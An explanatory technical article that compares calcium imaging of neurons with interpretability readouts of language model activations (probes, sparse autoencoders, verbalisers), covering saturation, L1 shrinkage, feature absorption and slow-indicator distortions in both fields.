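# Calcium imaging as a model for reading the internal activity of AI systems

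## Calcium imaging and the reading of activations: the basics

Calcium imaging is a method for following the activity of neurons through a microscope. Neurons communicate by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Spikes give off no light, but calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes. Researchers can fill the cell with an indicator, a dye or engineered protein that changes brightness when calcium binds to it, and infer the spikes from the changes in brightness.

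AI researchers have a related task. A language model computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, between receiving a text and producing an answer. Activations mean little to a human reader, so interpretability researchers build readouts, which are tools that turn them into a score, a named feature or a sentence of English. Both these researchers and neuroscientists use an indirect signal to infer something they care about. Neuroscientists have done this for longer and know a good deal about how such signals can mislead. How much of that knowledge applies to AI depends on how closely the two kinds of measurement resemble each other at each step.

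### From a spike to a trace

At rest, a neuron in the mouse cortex contains very little free calcium, about 50 to 100 nanomolar according to the review *Connectivity and circuitry in a dish versus in a brain*. During electrical activity, the level can rise to between 10 and 100 times that. The rise starts at the cell membrane, where the voltage change of a spike opens channels that let calcium ions in. Calcium imaging detects this rise, so the primer *Two-photon calcium imaging of neuronal activity* (Grienberger, Giovannucci and Zeiger, 2022) calls the method "an indirect way of assessing a neuron's level of activity".

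The ions then meet the indicator. Most laboratories now use one that the neurons make themselves, after researchers have delivered the gene with a harmless virus or bred mice that carry it. The GCaMP family of indicators joins calmodulin, a protein that binds calcium, to a modified green fluorescent protein. When calcium arrives, the calmodulin changes shape and clamps onto a neighbouring peptide, water can no longer reach the fluorescent part, and that part glows brightly under a laser. (The equations that relate calcium to brightness do not describe a straight line.)

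To collect the light, the experimenter usually replaces a piece of skull with a glass window. In two-photon microscopy, an infrared laser scans the tissue beneath. The indicator lights up almost only at the laser's focal spot, because a molecule must absorb two photons at nearly the same moment to fluoresce. A detector picks up the emitted light, and a common type of instrument produces about 30 to 40 images per second, each 512 by 512 pixels.

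Software does the rest. It aligns the frames to undo the animal's movements, works out which pixels belong to which neuron, and combines those pixels into one brightness value per frame. Some cells are brighter than others to begin with, so the program divides each change by the cell's own baseline:

ΔF/F = (F − F₀) / F₀

Here F is the fluorescence in a given frame and F₀ is the baseline. A cell that goes from 100 units to 160 has a ΔF/F of 0.6, or 60%. Grienberger and colleagues give roughly this value as the average response to a single spike for jGCaMP8s, an eighth-generation GCaMP indicator, in the mouse visual cortex. A cell's ΔF/F values over time make up its calcium trace.

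A trace records brightness, so researchers use spike inference, in which an algorithm estimates from the trace when the neuron fired or at what rate. Many such algorithms rely on a forward model, a set of equations that predict the fluorescence a given series of spikes would produce, and search for the spikes that fit the trace. When a neuron fires several times in quick succession, the individual spikes are often indistinguishable. Some electrical events do not appear in the trace at all. *Fast two-photon imaging of subcellular voltage dynamics in neuronal tissue* points out that calcium indicators largely miss voltage changes that move little calcium, including those that make a neuron less likely to fire.

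The software stage also leaves much to the experimenter's judgement. *What Is My Neuron Doing?* (McDannald, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Huang and colleagues imaged cortical neurons while animals explored a raised maze with open and enclosed arms. The team analysed the same recordings in 120 ways, varying choices such as the width of the time bins, the tracking of the animal's position and the statistical test. A neuron's label, such as "prefers the open arms", changed dramatically from one combination of choices to another.

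Researchers accept the drawbacks of calcium imaging mostly because electrodes have limits of their own. An electrode detects spikes directly, and Grienberger and colleagues still regard electrodes as the gold standard for recording them. But inserting one injures the tissue, the number of cells within reach is limited, and the experimenter usually cannot see the cells while placing it, which favours very active neurons of unknown type. With an indicator, the experimenter can choose the cell type through genetics, see where each cell lies, and return to the same cells for weeks or months. Imaging often records thousands of cells at once, according to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*. Conventional two-photon microscopes image a patch of brain up to about a millimetre across, but *Ultra-wide-field, deep, adaptive two-photon microscopy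 for multi-scale neuronal imaging* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that resolves single cells over more than 50 square millimetres.

These advantages are not guaranteed in every preparation. *Microendoscopic calcium imaging in motor cortices of macaques during rest and movement* reports that researchers could not routinely find the same neurons again from one session to the next, and suggests that the brain had shifted relative to the lens. Indicators that respond to voltage itself would remove the calcium step, but the Allen Institute's course page *Calcium imaging* describes them as not yet routine in awake, behaving animals. McDannald writes that no technique for monitoring neural activity has become more widespread than calcium imaging.

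### From a token to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish the bank in "She deposited the cheque at the bank" from the bank of a river.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the two operations that make up a standard layer. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, so that something about "deposited" can reach "bank". A small network called an MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each operation adds its result to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling,

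h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ. This running sum, the residual stream, is a common place to take a reading. After the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Recording h(ℓ) takes a few lines of code that copy the numbers as the program computes them. Interpreting the numbers is harder, because a single unit in the network often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore cannot search the several thousand values for the one that stands for "financial institution". Instead, they use three main methods to compute something from the whole vector.

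A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The researcher collects activations h from many sentences already labelled "money" or "river", then fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for one group and low for the other. The same formula can then score new sentences.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions, called features, commonly between 2 and 16 times as many as the activation has numbers, and rebuilds each activation h from just a few of them. In the standard version, training minimises

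‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, z lists how strongly each feature is active, and a larger λ leaves fewer features switched on. The features arrive without names. Researchers, or another language model, supply those later by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active.

A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. In LatentQA, a method that Barez and colleagues explain, researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and save an activation from that moment. They then train the verbaliser to use the activation to correctly answer a question about how the assistant writes its replies. After many such examples, they can ask the verbaliser about activations whose content they do not know.

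Readouts leave the model unchanged, whereas in an intervention the researcher changes an activation and observes the effect on the model's behaviour. Ablation overwrites the activation, or part of it, with zeros, an average or some other neutral value. Patching overwrites it with the corresponding activation from a different input. If the researcher patches the "bank" activation from a sentence about a river into the sentence about the cheque, and the model then writes about water, that is evidence that the model uses the information in the patched activation. A successful probe shows only that the information is decodable, meaning that an observer can extract it.

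### How the steps correspond

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the probe back to neuroscience, where from the early 2000s researchers trained classifiers to tell from brain scans what a person was looking at. Several groups brought the idea to artificial networks in 2016. Ivanova et al. consider what AI researchers can learn from the earlier work in neuroscience, and conclude that the right design for a probe depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

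Researchers can relate a feature to a system's activations with either a decoder, which predicts the feature from the activations, or an encoder, which predicts the activations from the feature. An encoder measures how much of the activity the feature accounts for, so it can show which of two equally decodable features is closer to what the system represents.

The other choice is how flexible the probe may be. Neuroscientists commonly warn that a flexible enough classifier could identify objects from activity in the retina, yet nobody thinks the retina recognises objects. The information is in the pattern of light, and later stages of the brain do the recognising. Similarly, if each layer of a network computes only from the one before, the earlier layers must contain any information about the input that a late layer contains, and a sufficiently powerful probe will find it in all of them.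 Ivanova and colleagues therefore accept unlimited flexibility when the question is whether a feature is predictable. To find out whether the next stage could readily use the feature, many neuroscientists allow only linear probes. The paper treats this as a reasonable but flawed test, since most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, as are many of the computations in a neuron's branches.

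Other papers compare AI interpretability with neuroscience more broadly. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He and colleagues (2024) organise AI interpretability by the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for the brain: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. They group probes with neuroscience's decoding models and list precise intervention as one advantage of working on AI. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls linear probes "essentially equivalent" to multi-voxel pattern analysis, a standard way of classifying brain scans. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to the neuroscientific hypothesis that brains represent information with a few active elements out of many, which researchers tested in the 1990s against cells in the visual cortex.

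Work on probes compares the AI readout to an analysis that a neuroscientist runs on existing recordings, with little attention to how the recordings were made or what information was lost in the process. A search of preprints found no comparison of AI readouts with calcium indicators in particular. The closest match, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), applies an SAE to a transformer trained on calcium traces but does not compare SAEs with calcium imaging. The first four rows below are therefore inferences from the two literatures. The last row is supported by *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, which lists ablation among the tools that neuroscientists have brought to the study of AI.

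| Imaging experiment | Language model | Where the pair differs |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Activations | Imaging never records the spikes; code copies the activations exactly |
| Indicator | Readout (probe, SAE or verbaliser) | Protein chemistry sets the indicator's response; training sets the readout's |
| ΔF/F | Readout score | ΔF/F is relative to the cell's baseline; the scale of a score depends on how researchers built the readout |
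| Spike inference | Interpretation of the score | An electrode can check inferred spikes; many properties of interest in AI have no such check |
| Optogenetic inactivation (silencing neurons with light) | Ablation or patching | Light silences cells approximately; code sets an activation to any chosen value |

The second row departs from the published parallel by matching the indicator with the readout. Each is the first place, in an imaging experiment or a language model, where information about the underlying activity gets lost or distorted, so this match seems more useful for tracking down errors. If a probe is treated as a decoder instead, it corresponds to a decoder run on calcium traces, and the indicator has no counterpart.

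The main difference between the two kinds of measurement is that activations carry no measurement noise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) says that researchers can measure and manipulate the internal variables of a deep learning model "with perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of a brain. In an imaging study, errors enter before the data are recorded, and researchers can't check a doubtful trace against the spikes that produced it unless an electrode was recording from the same cell at the time. An AI researcher who doubts a probe can go back to the saved activations, train a different probe on them and compare the scores.

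Another difference is that the neuroscientist knows what a spike is but has to estimate whether one occurred, while the AI researcher has every activation but has to work out what it stands for. The neuroscientist would still have to work out what the spikes stand for, even with a perfect record of them. Two probes for the meaning of "bank", trained on different sets of sentences, can give different scores for the same vector, and knowing the vector exactly does not settle which probe is right.

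## Nonlinear response and saturation

An indicator doesn't brighten in proportion to the calcium around it. The calmodulin in a GCaMP molecule can hold up to four calcium ions, and the molecule glows brightly only once several have attached. Each ion that attaches makes it easier for the next to attach, an effect called cooperative binding. When calcium is scarce, most molecules hold too few ions to glow brightly, so a small rise in calcium adds little light, but a further rise adds a lot. Once nearly every molecule is full, more calcium adds hardly any light.

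### From spikes to brightness

The Hill equation summarises this behaviour:

f = cⁿ / (cⁿ + Kⁿ)

Here f is the fraction of the indicator in its bright state, c is the concentration of free calcium, and K is the concentration at which half the indicator is bright. The exponent n, called the Hill coefficient, sets how steeply brightness rises around K. When n = 1 there is no cooperativity and the curve flattens steadily as calcium increases, while for n above 1 it is S-shaped.

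As an illustration, suppose that n = 2.3, K = 375 nM, calcium rests at 50 nM, and each spike adds 100 nM. Suppose also that the spikes come too quickly for the cell to clear any calcium between them. One spike takes calcium to 150 nM and raises f from about 0.01 to 0.11. A second raises f to 0.28. Subtracting the resting level and dividing by the one-spike signal gives these values:

| Spikes | Calcium (nM) | Signal, relative to one spike | Signal per spike |
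|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 250 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 450 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1,050 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2,050 | 9.8 | 0.5 |

A single spike produces about a tenth of the largest possible signal, so noise can easily hide it. The signal grows faster than the spike count during short bursts, then flattens at higher counts. These two effects happen to cancel at ten spikes, which give roughly ten times the signal of one. Ten spikes are hard to tell apart from twenty because the signal is already near its maximum.

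The indicator's nonlinear response affects how selective a neuron appears. A quiet neuron that fires four spikes for a vertical pattern and one for a horizontal pattern has a response ratio of 4 to 1 in spikes and 6 to 1 in fluorescence. A busy neuron that fires twenty spikes for the vertical pattern and ten for the horizontal has a ratio of 2 to 1 in spikes and 1.07 to 1 in fluorescence. The same indicator therefore makes the quiet neuron look more selective than it is and the busy neuron look much less selective than it is.

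The shape of the distortion also varies between indicators and brain areas. *Improved hyperacuity estimation of spike timing from calcium imaging* compared fluorescence with the sum of the responses expected from individual spikes. Fluorescence roughly matched the sum in the cerebellum. In the hippocampus, bursts imaged with the synthetic dye OGB-1 gave less light than the sum, and in the visual cortex, bursts imaged with GCaMP6f gave more. GCaMP5 is roughly linear between 10 and 150 spikes per second, according to *Ocular dominance-dependent binocular combination of monocular neuronal responses in macaque V1*, but outside that range weak signals can look too weak and strong ones too strong. Newer indicators distort the signal less. Zhang, Rózsa and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and sensitive GCaMP calcium indicators for imaging neural populations*, report Hill coefficients of 1.9 to 2.2 for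 the jGCaMP8 family, compared with 3.1 for jGCaMP7f.

### Distorted tuning curves

Neuroscientists often summarise a visual neuron by its tuning curve, which plots its response against a property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of a striped pattern (a grating). When the grating's contrast increases, the neuron's spike rate rises by about the same factor at every orientation, so the curve grows taller but keeps its shape.

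Experimenters who imaged the primary visual cortex (V1) of ferrets used this property to check their indicator. Their fluorescence curves changed shape, consistent with saturation clipping the high-contrast peaks by about 40%. The effect was weaker in mouse V1. The curves kept their shape when the gratings appeared in a random sequence. Rapidly changing stimuli are better at keeping spike rates in the range where the indicator is close to linear, so experimenters can reduce the distortion by choosing such stimuli.

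The weaker effect in mice is consistent with several earlier studies, which, according to *Long-term down-regulation of GABA decreases orientation selectivity without affecting direction selectivity*, argued that neurons in the mouse visual cortex fire too slowly to saturate the indicator. At low rates the opposite error is more likely, because GCaMP responses generally rise more steeply as firing increases. *Uniform spatial pooling explains topographic organization and deviation from receptive-field scale invariance* warns that this artificially narrows tuning curves in most conditions.

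*Three-dimensional mapping of microcircuit correlation structure* reports the tuning of five V1 cells, measured both with an electrode and by inferring firing rates from fluorescence. The two methods agreed on every cell's preferred orientation to within 5 degrees. They also agreed on the width of the tuning curve for three cells, but imaging underestimated it by 13 and 15 degrees for the two most narrowly tuned cells, probably because imaging and spike inference suppress weak responses more than strong ones.

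The distortion affects some analyses less than others. *Information Theoretic Approaches to Deciphering the Neural Code with Functional Fluorescence Imaging* applied a realistic nonlinearity to 10,000 simulated GCaMP6f traces and found that it somewhat changed estimates of how much information a neuron carries but did not overturn the results from a linear model.

### Electrodes and imaging compared

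*Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison of calcium imaging and electrode recording. The team used two datasets that the Allen Institute had collected with closely matched equipment, procedures and visual stimuli. One contained 41,578 neurons imaged with GCaMP6f in 170 mice, and the other 11,030 neurons recorded with silicon electrodes in 52 mice. They kept only cells that were probably excitatory, from five visual areas. Because the two methods sampled different cells, they could compare only the overall distributions.

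They measured preference, responsiveness and selectivity. A neuron's preferred stimulus was the one that drove it most strongly, and the neuron counted as responsive if it reacted significantly on at least a quarter of that stimulus's presentations. Their main measure of selectivity was lifetime sparseness, which is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every stimulus and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

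Preferences matched well between imaging and electrode recordings, but electrode recordings showed a larger share of responsive neurons for every stimulus, and imaging showed higher selectivity. Cortical layer and how much the mice ran explained almost none of these differences.

The researchers then tested whether the indicator could be responsible. They fed the electrode spikes into a forward model of GCaMP6f and ran the same event-detection software on the synthetic traces as on the real ones. The model includes cooperative binding, with a Hill coefficient of 2.42 fitted to cells recorded with both electrodes and calcium imaging. In the model, four spikes in a quick burst produced a signal many times larger than four spikes spread over two seconds.

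Nearly every neuron became more selective. For drifting gratings, the mismatch between the two selectivity distributions fell from 0.41 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Random subsamples of the imaging data differed from each other by only 0.064 on average, so the model removed most of the discrepancy but left some unexplained.

The forward model left the fraction of responsive neurons roughly unchanged, because the neurons that switched between responsive and unresponsive, about 8% of the total, did so in similar numbers each way. Siegle and colleagues had expected single spikes missed by imaging to explain why it found fewer responsive cells. They concluded instead that most of the difference came from the electrodes, which cannot detect a neuron that stays silent. By one estimate, their electrodes detected about 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, while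 the true density of excitatory cells is about 90,000. Software can also wrongly assign a busy neuron's spikes to a quiet neighbour, which makes the neighbour look responsive.

Dropping the least active imaged neurons to correct for these biases made responsiveness match between the imaging and electrode data, but it worsened the mismatch in selectivity. Keeping only the electrode recordings with no detectable contamination reduced both mismatches.

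Software also caused part of the difference. Siegle and colleagues compared two algorithms for extracting events from a fluorescence trace, one with a penalty that suppresses small events and one without. On 32 recordings with known spikes, the two algorithms' outputs correlated about equally with the true firing rate (0.48 and 0.50), but the unpenalised algorithm had a false-positive rate of 21%, against 8% for the other. Its false events were too small to affect the correlation much, but they were always positive, so they added up over many trials. For one neuron, orientation selectivity was 0.91 with the penalised algorithm and 0.45 with the unpenalised one. Filtering out small events removed most of the difference.

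These biases can change scientific conclusions. An earlier analysis of the imaging data sorted neurons by which of four kinds of stimuli they responded to reliably. Only about 10% responded to all four, and the largest group responded to none, which suggested that classical models describe many of these neurons poorly. In the same analysis of the electrode data, about 40% responded to all four, and every neuron responded to at least one. When the researchers raised the electrode threshold for a reliable response from 25% to 40% of trials, the two sets of results became very similar.

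### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

Like a calcium indicator, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suppress weak signals more than strong ones. The comparison is an inference from the two literatures, but the effect in SAEs is well documented. It comes from the L1 penalty, the term λ‖z‖₁ in the standard training loss, which increases with the total strength of the SAE's active features.

The effect is easiest to see with one feature. Let x be the strength with which the feature is present in an activation, and a the strength that the SAE reports, which cannot be negative. The loss is

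(x − a)² + λa

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives −2(x − a) + λ = 0, so the best value is

a = x − λ/2

If x is below λ/2, then x − λ/2 is negative, and the best allowed value is zero. With λ = 1, an input of 0.4 becomes 0, an input of 1 becomes 0.5 and an input of 5 becomes 4.5. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use the input of 1 to illustrate this effect, called shrinkage. Tibshirani described it in 1996 as a general property of L1 penalties, as *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes.

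The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every active feature, so weak features lose the largest proportion of their value. If it subtracts 0.5, inputs of 5 and 1 become 4.5 and 0.5, and their ratio rises from 5 to 1 to 9 to 1. This resembles the response of a calcium indicator at low firing rates. The resemblance does not extend to high firing rates, where the indicator saturates, because the L1 penalty sets no ceiling and an input of 500 becomes 499.5.

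A real SAE has thousands of overlapping features and learns them together, so the formula is only a guide. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured the effect in a small synthetic network whose true features were known. Bal froze each SAE's choice of active features and adjusted only their strengths to reconstruct the activations as well as possible. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average and the reconstruction error fell by 91%. In a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, the average strength changed by only 0.05%.

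### Designs that remove the shrinkage

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that scaling the features back up after training does not fully fix the problem, because the penalty also influences which directions the SAE learns.

An alternative, the Gated SAE, splits the encoder into two parts. One part determines which features are on, and the other estimates how strong they are. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first. Because the parts share most of their weights, the result is equivalent to a JumpReLU, which outputs zero for inputs below a threshold and leaves inputs above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, inputs of 0.4, 1 and 5 become 0, 1 and 5. In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction.

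A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. It does not change the strengths of the features it keeps, but whether it keeps a feature depends on how strong the others are. If k is 2 and three features have strengths 5, 3 and 1, the third is set to zero. If that feature had a strength of 1 in another activation and was the strongest there, the SAE would report it as 1. A calcium indicator has no equivalent, because a neuron's brightness does not depend on how it ranks among the neurons in the field of view.

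Dropping the L1 penalty can make an SAE's most important features less reproducible, according to Delisle and Tan (2026) in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs several times on the same activations from different random starting points. For each SAE, they picked the 50 features whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions, then looked for the same features in another run. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top features in TopK SAEs recurred, compared with 100% in SAEs with an L1 penalty. In Gemma-2-9B, 90% recurred in TopK SAEs and 95% in SAEs with an L1 penalty, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

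Delisle and Tan trace the difference to a single direction that dominates the activations in the affected models. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from one feature aligned with it or from several tilted features whose errors cancel, and both solutions score equally well in training. An L1 penalty favours the first, because tilted features need larger strengths to rebuild the same direction. When the researchers added a mild penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, recurrence rose from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in reconstruction quality. The penalty that biases the size of a feature therefore also helps determine which features the SAE finds.

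### What SAEs still miss

An SAE without shrinkage can still miss much of what is in an activation. The usual measure is variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE can rebuild. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs with trained thresholds and a penalty on the number of active features instead of an L1 penalty. On the paper's test prompts, these SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22.

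A high share of explained variance can also be misleading. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied lay along one direction. An SAE that reconstructed this direction perfectly and nothing else could therefore explain up to 99.9% of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

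Many published SAEs are less affected by this problem because their developers rescaled the activations or removed extreme values before training. For the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 collections, the share of variance left unexplained was typically only 2% to 5% higher, in relative terms, outside the dominant direction than overall. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the overall share. Even a sound figure is limited evidence about a model. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explained about as much variance in an untrained network as in a trained one.

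The two event-detection algorithms that Siegle and colleagues compared had a similar problem. They correlated about equally with the true firing rate because large events dominated the correlation. The small events that changed a neuron's apparent selectivity barely affected it. In both fields, an overall accuracy score can be high while the estimate of the weak part of the signal is badly wrong.

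An SAE can also miss a feature because its encoder lets only positive values through. In Bal's synthetic network, the better of two SAEs learned a matching direction for each of the 22 well-represented features, but two of those features never activated their matching SAE feature. Each lay on the same axis as another feature but pointed the opposite way. The SAE had only one feature for each shared axis, and it activated for only one of the two directions. Calcium indicators are similarly insensitive to voltage changes that make a neuron less likely to fire.

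### Saturated probe scores

Probes can saturate too. Many programs pass a linear probe's score, s = w·h + b, through a sigmoid to turn it into a number between 0 and 1 that users can treat as a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 4 becomes a probability of 0.982, and a score of 8 becomes 0.9997. On a chart, the two are almost indistinguishable, like ten and twenty spikes in the earlier example.

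In this case, the researcher can easily avoid the saturation by reading the probe's score s before the sigmoid. They can also recover s from the probability p with s = ln(p / (1 − p)), as long as the program has not rounded p too heavily. Whether a score of 8 means twice as much as a score of 4 depends on how the researcher trained and tested the probe.

Microscopy doesn't offer this option, because the optical signal begins with the indicator. Researchers can instead invert the Hill equation, which works reasonably well where the curve is steep, but where it is flat, small errors in the signal become large errors in the estimated number of spikes. In the earlier example, a signal of 9.5 corresponds to about 13 spikes, but an error of 0.3 in either direction gives estimates ranging from 10 to 19.

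An SAE's threshold is as easy to bypass as a sigmoid, since the program computes each feature's value before applying the threshold. Reading those values would recover the 0.4 that the threshold removed, but it would also produce small values for thousands of features that are not really present, because SAE directions overlap. The choice between the two event-detection algorithms was similar, since dropping the penalty let in both weak signals and false ones.

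### Do SAEs make features look too selective?

Shrinkage exaggerates the ratio between strong and weak responses, and any threshold reduces weak responses below it to zero, so both should raise measured selectivity. Siegle and colleagues found that measured selectivity rose when they discarded small events from calcium traces.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) provides the closest evidence. Researchers usually name a feature from the texts that activate it. Those texts can show that the feature responds only to harmful requests, for example, but not that it responds to all of them. Tian and colleagues therefore gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the fraction of new texts that also activated the feature. They call this fraction the feature's sensitivity.

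Among 1,347 easily interpreted features in an SAE with about a million, most responded to more than half of the new texts, but 82 responded to half or fewer, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts did not cause these failures. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

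Shrinkage may contribute to these silences. Standard SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, had the lowest sensitivity of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and were among the lowest on Pythia-160M, although Tian and colleagues consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions about individual designs. They mainly recorded whether a feature was on or off, which gives little information about exaggerated ratios between strong and weak responses. They also had to exclude rare features and those that depend on long stretches of text.

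Another cause, feature absorption, has no counterpart in an indicator's response curve. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for words that start with S and a specific one for the word "short". Training penalizes using both features more than using one, so it encourages the SAE to switch on only the specific feature when "short" appears. The general feature then does not respond to "short", even though the word starts with S. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a general feature responds to seven of ten relevant words, and other features cover the remaining three.

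Absorption could explain why larger SAEs have lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that many of the features added as SAEs grow are more selective versions of existing ones, so each of these can respond in cases where a general feature should have.

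So SAEs probably make some concepts look more narrowly represented than they are, though the effect seems modest for most of the features tested. The effect is also harder to define than in imaging, where a neuron's spikes exist whether or not anyone images the cell and so give a true selectivity for comparison. An SAE feature is partly a product of training, and a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short" really is that selective. But the language model may still represent the fact that "short" starts with S.

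A researcher can test that conclusion by training a probe on the saved activations to detect words that start with S and checking whether it responds to "short". Correcting the feature's strength would not help, because absorption has set it to exactly zero and a different feature now represents the information that "short" starts with S.

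## Slow indicators and averaged readouts

A spike lasts about a millisecond and calcium enters the neuron almost as quickly, but the fluorescence takes longer to rise. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the speed of earlier GCaMPs was limited by calmodulin closing around its peptide after calcium had bound. The fluorescence then fades more slowly than it rose. A calcium trace is therefore a delayed and smoothed version of the neuron's firing.

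### Rise and decay times

An indicator's half-rise time is how long its fluorescence takes to reach half its peak after a spike, and its half-decay time is how long it takes to fall from its peak to half. Most widely used GCaMPs have half-rise times of roughly 100 ms. Zhang and colleagues developed the jGCaMP8 indicators, which have half-rise times under 5 ms in the mouse visual cortex and can separate two spikes 20 ms apart. Their decay is still much slower, with a half-decay time of about 200 ms for jGCaMP8s, the most sensitive member of the family.

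Because of this slow decay, light from earlier spikes is still present when new spikes arrive. Suppose that a neuron has been firing steadily at 20 spikes per second and suddenly drops to 5. Suppose also that the indicator is linear, rises instantly, and decays exponentially with a time constant τ, the time in which the light from one spike falls to 37% of its starting value. If the trace is scaled to read in spikes per second, then t seconds after the drop it reads

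5 + 15·e^(−t/τ)

With τ = 1 s, the trace still reads about 14 after 0.5 s and 9 after 1.3 s. If the neuron slowed for only half a second and then returned to 20 spikes per second, the trace would never fall below about 14. An indicator with a half-decay time of 200 ms follows the change much more closely, reading 7.7 after 0.5 s and 5.2 after 1.3 s.

### One task, recorded with electrodes and with imaging

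A lag like this matters most when neurons change their activity within a second or so. In *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested its effects in mice performing a delayed-response task. A mouse felt a pole with its whiskers, waited about 1.3 seconds for a sound, and then licked left or right to report where the pole had been. Many neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area, fire differently before left and right licks.

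The team recorded 720 of these neurons with silicon electrodes in 19 mice. In separate experiments with the same task, they imaged 1,493 neurons to which a virus had delivered the slow indicator GCaMP6s, 2,293 neurons in a mouse bred to carry GCaMP6s, and 2,672 neurons in mice bred to carry the faster but less sensitive GCaMP6f. They compared neurons from similar depths and kept only probable pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type.

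Some neurons preferred one lick direction throughout the trial. Others, which Wei and colleagues call multiphasic, preferred one direction for at least a third of a second and later preferred the other for at least as long. Multiphasic neurons made up 31% of neurons in the electrode recordings but only 4% to 5% in the GCaMP6s recordings. They made up 3% in the GCaMP6f recordings, compared with 20% in electrode recordings from the same shallower depths. An indicator can hide this switch because light from the earlier activity is still fading when the later preference begins.

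The gap could also have come from errors in the electrode recordings. If the software merges the spikes of two neurons with different preferences, the result can look like one multiphasic neuron. The team examined recordings from electrodes inside single cells, where such merging cannot happen, and found that 9 of 35 neurons were multiphasic. They also simulated merging and found that the software would have had to merge more than 10% of neurons completely with another to explain the gap.

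One spike inference algorithm raised the share of multiphasic neurons in the GCaMP6s data to 17% or 18%, closing about half of the gap. Another widened the gap by lowering the share.

The lag also changed how the activity of the whole population looked. In the electrode data, firing tended to peak at the transitions between stages of the task. In the imaging data, the peaks came later and were more spread out, so the neurons seemed to fire in sequence. A decoder trained to identify the current stage of the task switched sharply from one stage to the next when it was given spikes, but late and gradually when it was given fluorescence.

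A decoder trained to identify the lick direction became accurate later with GCaMP6s than with spikes, but smoothing made it more accurate in the end. Most of the neurons' preference for a direction was stable during the wait, so averaging over time removed noise without removing much signal. When the researchers averaged the spikes over one second, the electrode decoder was as accurate as the imaging one.

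### A forward model of the indicator

To find out whether the indicator could produce all these differences, Wei and colleagues built a forward model. It first adds up a contribution from every spike before time t:

c(t) = Σ e^(−(t − tₖ)/τ_d) · [1 − e^(−(t − tₖ)/τ_r)]

Here tₖ is the time of spike k, τ_r sets how fast its contribution rises, and τ_d sets how fast it decays. Neuroscientists call this shape a double-exponential kernel. The model then passes c through an S-shaped curve, which plays the same role as the Hill equation:

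ΔF/F = F_m / (1 + e^(−k(c − c½)))

F_m is the largest possible signal, c½ is the value of c that gives half of it, and k sets the steepness. The full model adds random noise at both steps.

The researchers fitted the model to neurons whose spikes and fluorescence they had recorded at the same time. On average, the model explained between 66% and 87% of the variance in fluorescence, depending on the indicator. The best-fitting parameter values varied widely between neurons. This may be one reason that spike inference did poorly, since an algorithm that assumes average values will infer spikes incorrectly for many neurons.

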